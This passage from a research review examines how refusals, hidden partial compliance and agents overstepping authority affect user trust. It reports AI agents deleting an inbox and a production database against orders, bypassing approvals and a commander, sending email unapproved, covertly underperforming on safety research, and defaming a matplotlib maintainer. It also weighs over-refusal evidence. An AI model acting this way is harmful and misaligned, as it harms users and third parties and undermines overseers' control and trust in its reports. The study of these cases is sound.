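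Unlike the human participants, most of the six scorers reacted strongly to the motive. With the harmless-looking questions, scores for direct and explained refusals rose sharply when the motive was malicious, and those for full and partial compliance fell. The scorers also disagreed with each other. On the harmful-looking questions, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance, the type of refusal people liked best, often scored lowest. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that it did well when the motive was harmless. They think these scores help explain why the nine chatbots they tested seldom used it. GPT-4o and its relatives refused directly more often than the others, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to redirect.

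The reward models may have been right to give the partial answers low scores, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to make those answers "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". A good reward model should mark down a vague answer to a question about vaccines when a clear one would do no harm.

Developers have since moved towards more careful partial answers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method introduced with GPT-5 that trains a model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which someone could ask while planning a celebration or building a bomb.

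### When the refusal is hidden

When the chatbot that Zheng and colleagues tested partially complied, it gave general information but never mentioned that it was leaving out the details. They describe the result as "an illusion of compliance". People may have liked this reply because they didn't realise that the chatbot had refused. A chatbot can also partially comply openly, by telling the user that it is leaving out the details.

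Participants rated direct refusals 4.18 points lower than full answers on how far the chatbot had complied, but partial compliance only 1.34 points lower. They noticed that the partial answers left something out but didn't see them as refusals. Their average rating of how transparent the chatbot seemed about deciding what to disclose was 4.41 for partial compliance and 4.25 for explained refusals, although only the explained refusals disclosed any such decision.

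Zheng and colleagues compare the tactic to politeness. People often give vague replies to avoid straining a relationship, and a chatbot that does the same avoids accusing an innocent user of bad intentions. But a friend who is vague about why they can't come to dinner does the host little harm, whereas a chatbot's user may make a decision without the information it left out.

The timing of the survey probably also made partial compliance look better than it would in real use, because participants rated each reply before trying to use it. One question asked for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. A real user who receives general remarks about backups may be satisfied until they try to recover the messages and find that they still don't know how. If they conclude that the chatbot couldn't give a better answer, they lose performance trust, perhaps unfairly. If they realise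 that it withheld information, they may lose moral trust and start to wonder which of its earlier answers were incomplete. A user who never notices that the answer was incomplete may give up, believing that there is nothing more to find out.

The experiment did not follow anyone to that point, and the closest evidence concerns a different fault, false answers from chatbots. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said their experience of such answers had not changed their trust, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. The reaction to a hidden refusal could be milder, since a vague answer may contain nothing false, or stronger, since the vagueness is deliberate. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots, pointed out that users can't avoid something they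 don't realise is happening. Some felt that the only remedy was to stop using the chatbot.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for steering a model to refuse clearly while explaining why and offering constructive alternatives. Going by the ratings for redirection, users will like this less than an answer that seems to comply. How much less is unclear, because redirection both stated the refusal and offered information on a different topic, while partial compliance did neither. Researchers could test how much the popularity of partial answers depends on concealing the refusal by adding a sentence to them, such as "I've left out the specific steps", and comparing the ratings.

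### When a chatbot says it doesn't know

A chatbot may also decline to answer because it lacks a reliable answer. Developers have good reason to want this, since the chatbot would otherwise often hallucinate (make a plausible but false statement). *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how people react to such refusals over a series of questions.

The 599 US participants each saw a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions, such as "What happens if you swallow gum?" One of the five groups received nine true answers and nine false ones. The chatbot refused two questions in two of the other groups and four questions in the last two, and the rest of its answers were split equally between true and false. In each of these pairs, one group saw only a statement that the chatbot was unable to answer. The other also saw a reason, either that it couldn't find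 enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and the accuracy of each actual answer.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | about 3.8 | about 3.9 |
| False answer | about 3.0 | about 3.1 |
| Rare refusal with a reason | 1.91 | not asked |
| Rare refusal without a reason | 1.23 | not asked |
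| Frequent refusal with a reason | 1.41 | not asked |
| Frequent refusal without a reason | 1.24 | not asked |

People were clearly more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Their accuracy ratings for false answers were close to the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that they were unsure about many of them, so the result doesn't show that they preferred answers they knew to be false. In a final survey, they were neutral on average about whether they would rather get some answer from an AI system than none.

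Nahar and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on ratings like these may learn that guessing scores higher than admitting ignorance. The danger is real, but the experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike such refusals. Participants weren't going to use the answers, so false ones did them no harm. The questions were also fairly easy. A chatbot that says it doesn't know what happens when someone swallows gum looks incompetent, but the same reply to an obscure legal question might seem prudent.

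### Reasons and frequency

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With frequent refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Nahar and colleagues infer that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer.

Repetition could also explain the difference. The researchers used only two reasons, worded almost identically each time, so people who got two refusals saw each reason once and people who got four saw each twice. An explanation may work less well the second time because it starts to sound like a stock phrase. Four different, specific reasons might have worked better.

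When the chatbot gave no reasons for refusing, the number of refusals made no difference to satisfaction, but satisfaction was already so close to 1, the lowest possible rating, that it could hardly fall further. The difference between two and four refusals in 18 replies is also small, so the experiment doesn't show how users react when a chatbot refuses half of their requests.

Giving reasons looked more helpful when participants were asked, after the session, to rate statements such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer". People who had received reasons were less negative about refusals in general, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same whether refusals had been rare or frequent. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can appreciate being given reasons while still disliking each refusal.

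Refusals didn't seem to lower people's ratings of the other replies. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.38 in the group without refusals and 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals. Replacing two average replies with two refusals rated 1.91 would lower the overall average by 0.16, which accounts for nearly all of the gap.

People did not put more faith in the chatbot's answers when it sometimes declined to give one. The researchers had also thought this might happen, because a chatbot that sometimes declines might seem more careful. On average, people rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 in the group without refusals and between 3.86 and 3.92 in the others. Ratings of false answers barely differed either.

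Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users do not automatically see caution as good judgement. In this experiment, though, the chatbot's caution did not make its answers more reliable. The researchers rotated the refused questions among participants, regardless of whether the chatbot would otherwise have been wrong, and half of its remaining answers were false in every group. Participants who thought its answers no more reliable than those of a chatbot that never refused were therefore right. To find out whether users can recognise useful caution, researchers would have to test a chatbot that refuses mainly when it would have been wrong, and give participants some way to learn how accurate its other answers are.

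### Which ratings measure trust

Most of the results so far are about satisfaction. The two larger experiments measured several things that are easily mistaken for trust, and only one experiment included questions explicitly about trust.

| Rating | Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, helpfulness, frustration | Zheng and colleagues | Reaction to one reply |
| Willingness to use again | Zheng and colleagues | Intended reliance |
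| Transparency | Zheng and colleagues | One part of moral trust, judged from one reply |
| Satisfaction | Nahar and colleagues | Reaction to one reply |
| Perceived accuracy | Nahar and colleagues | Belief in one answer, which is close to performance trust |
| Overall evaluation | Nahar and colleagues | Trust, mixed with warmth, competence, usefulness and intention to use |

Participants' willingness to use the chatbot again fell by almost three points after a direct refusal. This is a large drop, but it may not predict whether people would stop using a chatbot. Participants gave the rating immediately after a single disappointing reply, and people who leave a real chatbot have to find another one.

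The overall evaluation comes closest to measuring trust. After all 18 replies, participants rated the system on thirteen items, including "trustworthy", "believable" and "reliable". The average hardly differed between the five groups. On a five-point scale, the system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the ones that did (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). A large average loss is therefore unlikely, at least from a few refusals in a short session. Nahar and colleagues did not report the trust items separately for each group, so a small rise in trust could have offset a fall in usefulness. This is less likely because answers to all thirteen items tended to rise and fall together.

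People can evidently dislike a refusal intensely without thinking much less of the system that gave it, so frustration in the moment is a poor guide to lasting distrust. However, half of the answers in every group of the experiment were false, and trust in a chatbot that is usually right might fall further.

### People who dislike uncertainty

The average difference in overall evaluation was small, but differences between people were larger. Before the experiment, Nahar and colleagues measured participants' "need for cognitive closure", psychologists' term for a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. They used six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

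People whose need for closure was one standard deviation above the mean gave the system that never refused an overall score of 3.64, compared with about 3.23 for the systems that refused. People one standard deviation below the mean scored the system that never refused lower, at 3.06 compared with about 3.30. Only the gap among people with a high need for closure was statistically significant, so it isn't certain that people with a low need for closure, who tolerate uncertainty, prefer a chatbot that sometimes refuses. But the two groups' reactions may partly cancel out in the average.

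People were about 1.9 points less satisfied with refusals than with answers, whether their need for closure was high or low. Perhaps almost everyone dislikes an unanswered question, but people who want certainty are more inclined to hold it against the system. This fits the finding that, at the end of the session, only people with a high need for closure viewed refusals more negatively when refusals had been frequent. Giving reasons also improved these people's views of refusals the most.

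People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. Reducing refusals to please these users would expose them to more false answers, which they are less likely to recognise. Nahar and colleagues recommend keeping the same standard for everyone and giving these users fuller explanations or clearer suggestions about what to do next.

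### "I won't" and "I don't know"

Zheng and colleagues studied refusals that were mostly about possible harm, while Nahar and colleagues studied refusals about missing or conflicting information. Giving reasons helped modestly in both studies, and by a similar amount. An explained refusal scored 0.77 points higher than a direct one on the seven-point scale, and 0.68 points higher on the five-point scale when refusals were rare. In both studies, users were still much less satisfied with an explained refusal than with an answer.

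Admitting ignorance and refusing on ethical grounds could affect trust quite differently. A chatbot that says it doesn't know gives users a reason to doubt its ability, but perhaps also to think it honest. One that declines on ethical grounds may seem perfectly able to answer. An ethical refusal also poses a greater face threat, and an innocent person who has asked about household chemicals may resent the suspicion. Pasch's analysis of public votes on chatbots' answers, cited by Nahar and colleagues, found a large penalty for ethical refusals. The wording probably matters as well, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes labels for the different ways chatbots refuse.

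Users can't easily check which kind of refusal they have received. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the researchers assigned the reasons the chatbot gave, so these were not true accounts of why it had declined, yet they still raised satisfaction. A developer who cared only about satisfaction might therefore be tempted to have a chatbot claim ignorance when it is following a policy. That would avoid implying that the user had done something wrong, but anyone who rephrased the question and got an answer would discover that the first reply was untrue.

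Wester and colleagues covered both grounds for refusal but in separate studies, so a difference in results could come from the requests rather than the reasons for refusing. In a direct comparison, the chatbot would decline to answer the same question for everyone, and only its stated reason would vary. Researchers could use the MDMT to see whether "I don't know" lowers ratings such as "skilled" while "I won't" affects ratings such as "principled" and "has goodwill".

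## Evidence from real use: votes, conversation logs, interviews and incidents

Participants in the chatbot experiments mostly asked questions that researchers had chosen, and lost nothing when the chatbot declined. People who type their own requests usually want the result, so their behavior after a refusal is better evidence of how much they mind. Public collections of chatbot conversations contain thousands of refusals, but hardly any of the users in them answered a question about trust.

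### Votes on refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two language models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons to study whether people mind more when a chatbot refuses to answer than when it is unable to.

Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality. A technical refusal cites a limitation, such as having no access to current gold prices. A reply with a disclaimer states a reservation but still attempts the task. The program's labels matched Pasch's on 88 per cent of the replies set aside for testing.

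| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

An ethical refusal beat an ordinary answer in only one comparison in 25, and a technical refusal did so in about one in eight. Pasch also ran a regression controlling for which models were competing, each reply's length, how closely it followed the prompt, and whether the other reply was a refusal. In this regression, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. The 37-point drop is larger than the raw gap of 28 points, probably because a prompt that makes one model refuse often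 makes the other refuse too, and two refusals tend to tie.

This is the best evidence so far that people react worse to "I won't" than to "I can't", but the two kinds of refusal were responses to different requests. If someone asks for today's gold price and one model admits that it can't look it up, the other may invent a figure, and some voters will notice and vote for the honest reply. A model that declines to write a rude joke has no such advantage over one that writes it.

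Voters in Chatbot Arena penalise disclaimers far less than refusals. Zheng and colleagues found in an experiment that people mind partial compliance less than other refusals, but their chatbot hid what it was leaving out. The disclaimers in Chatbot Arena were open, and replies with an ethical disclaimer still won 27 per cent of their contests with ordinary answers. Voters will evidently tolerate reservations if they also get something useful. In Pasch's own example, however, the reply contains a disclaimer about not encouraging gambling, followed by the betting formula, so some of these replies withheld nothing.

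Voters were slightly more tolerant of refusals when the reason for refusing was obvious. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags requests involving things like violence, hate or crime. It flagged only 30 per cent of them, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11 per cent of the time on flagged prompts and 7 per cent on the others, but even on flagged prompts they lost about four times as often as they won. Refusals also lost less often on flagged prompts, but these percentages don't account for the other model's reply. Both models are more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, so voters may be less tolerant than the lower loss rate suggests.

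Longer ethical refusals won more often, by 9 points for each standard deviation of length. The wide margin of error suggests that Pasch calculated the standard deviation over all replies, most of which are much longer than a refusal. If so, few refusals differ enough in length to gain 9 points. Refusals worded more like the prompt also won slightly more often.

A vote shows which reply someone preferred, which is closer to satisfaction than to trust. The format probably also exaggerates people's dislike of refusals, because voters usually see an answer beside the refusal and know that one was possible. Pasch also left out the 14 per cent of conversations that went beyond one exchange, so the data omit anyone who argued with a refusal or rephrased the request before voting.

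Dislike of refusals can affect which models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, analysed user choice with votes from the same site, by then called LMArena. They found that proprietary models gave better replies but refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky prompts. A company whose model refuses a harmful request may therefore lose the user without preventing the harm.

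### Complaints in follow-up messages

Most chatbot users never vote on replies, but many send a second message, and some of those messages show what the user thought of the first reply. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages, without paying anyone to rate answers. The messages came from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and language models.

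The researchers first had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. It judged 82 per cent to be neutral, 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive, since people rarely thank a chatbot. When the researchers checked 200 by hand, about 86 per cent of the neutral ones were new requests. For the full dataset, the language model sorted messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and chose the neutral level whenever the evidence was weak. The researchers then reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the user had sent a similar, positive message within two turns. They discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

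People also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints will learn to score refusals lower. Peng and colleagues therefore had the language model flag complaints that were unjustified reactions to valid refusals. It found about 572, or 0.3 per cent of the data, and the researchers corrected the labels. They tested the effect on a benchmark that pairs a refusal with an answer and records which one the reward model scores higher.

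| Training data for the smaller reward model | Prefers refusing a dangerous request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

The reward model originally rewarded answering almost any request. Correcting it with a few hundred labels improved its scoring on dangerous requests, which Peng and colleagues stress, but also raised the share of harmless requests for which it scored a refusal higher than an answer from 3 to 28 per cent.

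Some of those 572 complaints may also have been fair. The reviewer was a language model, and Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals, but not technical ones, more favourably than human users do.

Correcting the labels makes sense for training a chatbot but not for studying trust, because users who resent a refusal may use the chatbot less even if the refusal was justified. Researchers who want to know how much refusing damages trust should keep the complaint and record separately whether the refusal was justified.

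### Users who leave without a word

Follow-up messages come only from people who stayed. Suppose a chatbot refuses requests from 100 people, of whom 40 leave and 60 write again, 15 of them to complain. The complaint rate in the log is 25 per cent. If everyone who left was annoyed, 55 per cent of all users were annoyed, but if they all accepted the refusal, only 15 per cent were. Researchers can't tell from the messages alone which figure is closer to the truth.

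*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimates how many people leave because of a refusal. The method relies on the fact that language models choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one user's request and grant an identical request from another. In one pair from the logs, two conversations began with the same request for a violent gangster-style speech. The user whose request was refused never wrote again, while the other user got the speech and continued. Over many near-identical prompts, the difference in how often people write again is a reasonable estimate of the effect of refusing, though a single pair proves nothing.

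Comparing refused users with everyone else overstates the effect of refusal, because risky prompts are refused more often and the people who send them tend to have shorter conversations anyway. In an invented example, 70 per cent of people continue after an ordinary prompt and 50 per cent after a risky one, whatever the reply. The chatbot receives 1,000 of each and refuses 50 of the ordinary prompts and 500 of the risky ones. About 52 per cent of the refused users continue, compared with 63 per cent of the others, a gap of 11 points even though refusal had no effect. In the real logs, refused users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue, but after adjustment for the prompt the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

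Kireyev studied 15 models, four of them with two separate samples of conversations, and had enough data for a fairly precise estimate in 13 cases. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, 17.4 points, compared with 9.8 for the version released in January 2024. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in a sample of general conversations but only 2.9 in a sample with extra risky prompts, so the effect of refusing seems to depend on the users as well as the model.

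The remaining messages can be misleading, because people may write again when they have not accepted the refusal. People seemed about 8 percentage points more likely to write again after GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request, although the margin of error was wide. Kireyev traced this to persistent users. Of all follow-ups after a refusal, 41 per cent were empty messages, which people sent to make the model try again. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78 per cent repeated or escalated the refused request.

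The estimates assume that matched conversations don't differ in any other way that affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues. The matching might miss, for example, a disguised attempt to get round the model's rules. The method also fails for models that refuse very consistently. Llama 2 13B Chat refused 68 per cent of risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev found too few comparable answers. A company with a very strict chatbot may therefore learn least from this method about how refusals affect whether its users continue.

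Whether a user writes again is also a poor measure of trust. Someone who retries a request five times probably believes that the model can do it but doesn't respect its reason for refusing, while someone who leaves after getting an answer may be content. Kireyev measured departures from a conversation, not from the product, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing the models. The results still show that a refusal makes some people stop writing, though usually far fewer than it appears from the raw logs.

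### An AI that goes over its user's head

A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but an agent that acts against instructions can make changes the user has to live with. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts about seven invented conversations, in each of which ChatGPT broke a different moral norm. In four, it clearly did something other than what the user wanted.

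| What the AI did | Called it bad, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Urged chaos and contradiction when asked to help structure a paper | 25 |
| Refused a worker's request for leisure and blocked non-work activities for 48 hours | 21 |
| Bypassed its user and sent military advice to superiors | 20 |
| Criticised someone who had asked for encouragement | 16 |

In the military conversation, the user asks for an analysis of the weather and advice on whether to advance. The AI produces the analysis but bypasses the user, sends it to senior officers and declares that "the commander's approval is inconsequential". The people who called this bad behaviour objected that the AI had acted without consent, gone beyond the request and ignored the chain of command. One doubted that the AI could understand the consequences of its actions or take responsibility for them.

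Five interviewees had mixed views. They generally thought the AI was probably right to act alone, even though this broke protocol, because it was trying to keep people safe. For many of them, the judgement depended on details the story left out, such as what the user had said earlier, what the user preferred, and what the organisation's rules allowed.

The warehouse robot also put safety above an order, and readers preferred it to the obedient one. But it only declined, and it told the person who gave the order. The military AI took the decision away from its user and boasted that its analysis was superior. Banks recorded many remarks about the AI's aggression, so we can't tell from the interviews how much people minded the bypass itself. A version in which the AI politely tells the user that it is also alerting a senior officer would help separate objections to the bypass from objections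 to the aggression.

Banks uses "non-performance" to mean giving a poor answer, avoiding the job or doing something other than what the user asked. Interviewees complained of it in six of the seven conversations, including ones about cruelty and cheating. They seem to have regarded failing to do the job as bad behaviour in itself. Many said they would stop using the model that gave the chaotic writing advice and find another. In several conversations, however, some interviewees blamed the programmers or the user instead of the AI.

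The sample was small and contained few conservatives, and one researcher interpreted all the answers. Some interviewees found the military story unrealistic because they had never come across an AI that acted on its own. That objection is weaker now that such agents are in common use.

### Delegation regret

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of handing tasks to an agent. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, with fictional files and a test email account.

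After each of five tasks, the students answered seven questions about the agent on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions covered success, trust, usefulness, how well they had understood what it would do, how much supervision it needed, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result. They also described the most confusing or risky part of the task in writing.

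| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. This differs from the usual loss of trust after a mistake and from the confusion people feel when they don't understand what a machine has done.

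Users can feel delegation regret even when the agent obeys. One student began a comment on the email task with "Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". The agent had written and sent the email as instructed, but the student still expected it to pause before an irreversible step. An agent can therefore lose trust by obeying too literally as well as by overstepping. In the schedule task, the agent came closer to overstepping when it saved a file that nobody had requested. This surprised eight students, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned the file.

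Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email task lowered trust because other people would see the result and the student could not take it back. High stakes alone didn't lower trust, which stayed high when the agent checked an assignment for submission. But there the agent only gave advice, which the student could ignore. The email task was also rated the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the email rather than the missing preview. The question about the "most confusing or risky" part invited complaints, and no comparison group used an agent that asked first.

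If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust fell from 3.90 to 3.10 when the agent sent the email and returned to 3.95 one task later. They seem to have distrusted the agent with email but not in general. The unwelcome email mostly made them want more supervision. At the end, they strongly wanted to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5), but none said they would refuse to use the agent at all. They expected almost as strongly to use such an agent in future if it had the right safeguards (4.45).

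### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted many emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, *Fortune*).

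Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks, and its good work there had gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings. But her real inbox was much bigger. When a session grows too long for the model's memory, the software compresses the earlier part, and Yue's order to wait was apparently lost this way. She called using the agent on her real inbox a "rookie mistake".

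The agent disobeyed an explicit order. If the order was no longer in its memory, the cause was closer to a fault than to defiance, but the result was the same for Yue.

Nobody measured Yue's trust before or after, so we can't tell how much she lost, but her case does show how good evidence can lead a user to trust an agent too much. The agent was reliable on the small inbox, but the fault depended on the length of the job, which a small trial can't test. In the student study, success at finding files would also have been a poor guide to whether the agent would pause before sending an email.

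The story also reached people who had never used the agent. Yue's post had almost 10 million views by early March, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress, a technology conference in Barcelona. There, the researcher Kate Crawford asked how anyone could delegate to such systems "in a trusted way". One agent's mistake may have lowered trust in agents generally, but no study appears to have measured this.

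### What incident records contain

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "boundary violation", covers agents that reached or acted beyond what their users understood they had delegated. All 12 occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone, but users had less chance to notice a failure in time, stop it or undo it when the agent had more autonomy.

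The incidents differ in whether the people affected could stop the agent. A journalist could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love for him. A company founder ordered a freeze on changes, but Replit's coding agent deleted a production database anyway, and he found out only afterward. When Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required approval and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours, the people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, so they had no trust in it to lose, and a survey of its users would have missed them.

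Incident databases can't show how common such failures are because they contain only cases that went wrong and attracted attention, so an unrequested schedule file would never appear in one. Wang and colleagues also found that reports rarely describe what approvals an agent needed or how much it did in the background. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a user trusted the agent too much or had no practical way to supervise it.

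### How often agents overstep

To measure how often agents overstep, researchers also have to record the runs in which nothing goes wrong. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 test tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply without the user's authorisation.

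The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one set-up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one with the Chinese model GLM 5.3. Agents overstepped about as often in the runs they completed (19.1 per cent) as they did overall.

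| Comparison | Rate of overstepping |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action harmful or harmless in itself | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious planted instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The difference between malicious instructions and ordinary pressure is statistically significant, and so is the difference between consulting the user and not doing so. The other two differences are not. Agents that asked first overstepped less, but the researchers did not assign agents to ask, so the tasks in which they asked may have differed in other ways. The simulated user also rejected any unauthorised action the agent proposed. A real user who approves requests out of habit would offer less protection.

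Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known cases of overstepping, added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. Agents probably overstep less often in everyday tasks. However, the researchers' count includes only the unauthorised actions they listed in advance for each task, so it misses any others.

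They also argue that overstepping damages trust whether or not any harm follows. The benchmark can't test this because no person rated the agents, although the students' reaction to the email makes it plausible. The benchmark does give an idea of how many occasions for distrust might arise. More than a third of the overstepping (36.6 per cent) occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm, and users may never notice these cases.

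Users cannot adjust their trust in response to behavior they don't know about, and an agent's own report may not reveal it. One student in the study by Pochampally and colleagues complained about a file that the agent had not mentioned. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

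## How to detect hostility toward third parties

Most of the measures described so far concern an agent's user. A third party is someone other than the agent's user or operator who is affected by what the agent or user does. An agent that departs from its instructions might attack a third party, or a user whom the agent has refused might direct their anger at one.

A user's trust score can miss hostility toward third parties, whether it comes from the agent or the user. An agent may do excellent work for its user while smearing a stranger, and the user may never see the smear or may approve of it. A user whose request was refused may still trust the chatbot but snap at a colleague. Researchers therefore have to look for hostility directly. Hostility here means words or acts that attack, threaten, demean or seek to damage a person, and it doesn't include disagreement or accurate reports.

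### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh described the attack in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), available in the AI Incident Database, and in three follow-up posts under the same title.

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the deleted inbox. It submitted a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners.

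The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the wider internet for personal information. The post blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition, accused him of prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in the project's discussion, with the comment "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib". Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the comment in full. The agent later apologised.

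Shambaugh had never given the agent a task. The agent's owner kept it running for six days after the attack, so the owner's trust does not seem to have collapsed.

The attack also persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post and not to his. This is one person's impression of comments about himself, but readers sent to the agent's post plausibly sided with it more often, since few people check every claim they read.

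### How far the owner directed the attack

The incident is an example of noncompliance only if the agent did something its owner had not told it to do. The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published on his blog, The Shamblog, the owner says they told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently, and then mostly left it alone. When it reported a comment, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

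The owner denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. Nobody can verify this. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably because the owner left out a "not".

The owner also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the owner's account is true, the agent overstepped, because permission to blog about code doesn't extend to a personal attack. It arguably also disobeyed the instruction not to be an asshole. If the owner ordered the attack, the agent was following instructions.

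Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is a record, also on The Shamblog, of the account being active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that the agent attacked without direction, because an owner could have ordered the post with a single short message. Willison likewise thought that an OpenClaw agent might do such a thing on its own, but that an owner could easily prompt it to.

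In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses the incident to discuss who should be legally liable when an agent harms someone. Yao relies on Shambaugh's account, so the paper doesn't independently confirm what happened. Yao identifies the log of messages between the owner and the agent as the evidence that would help most.

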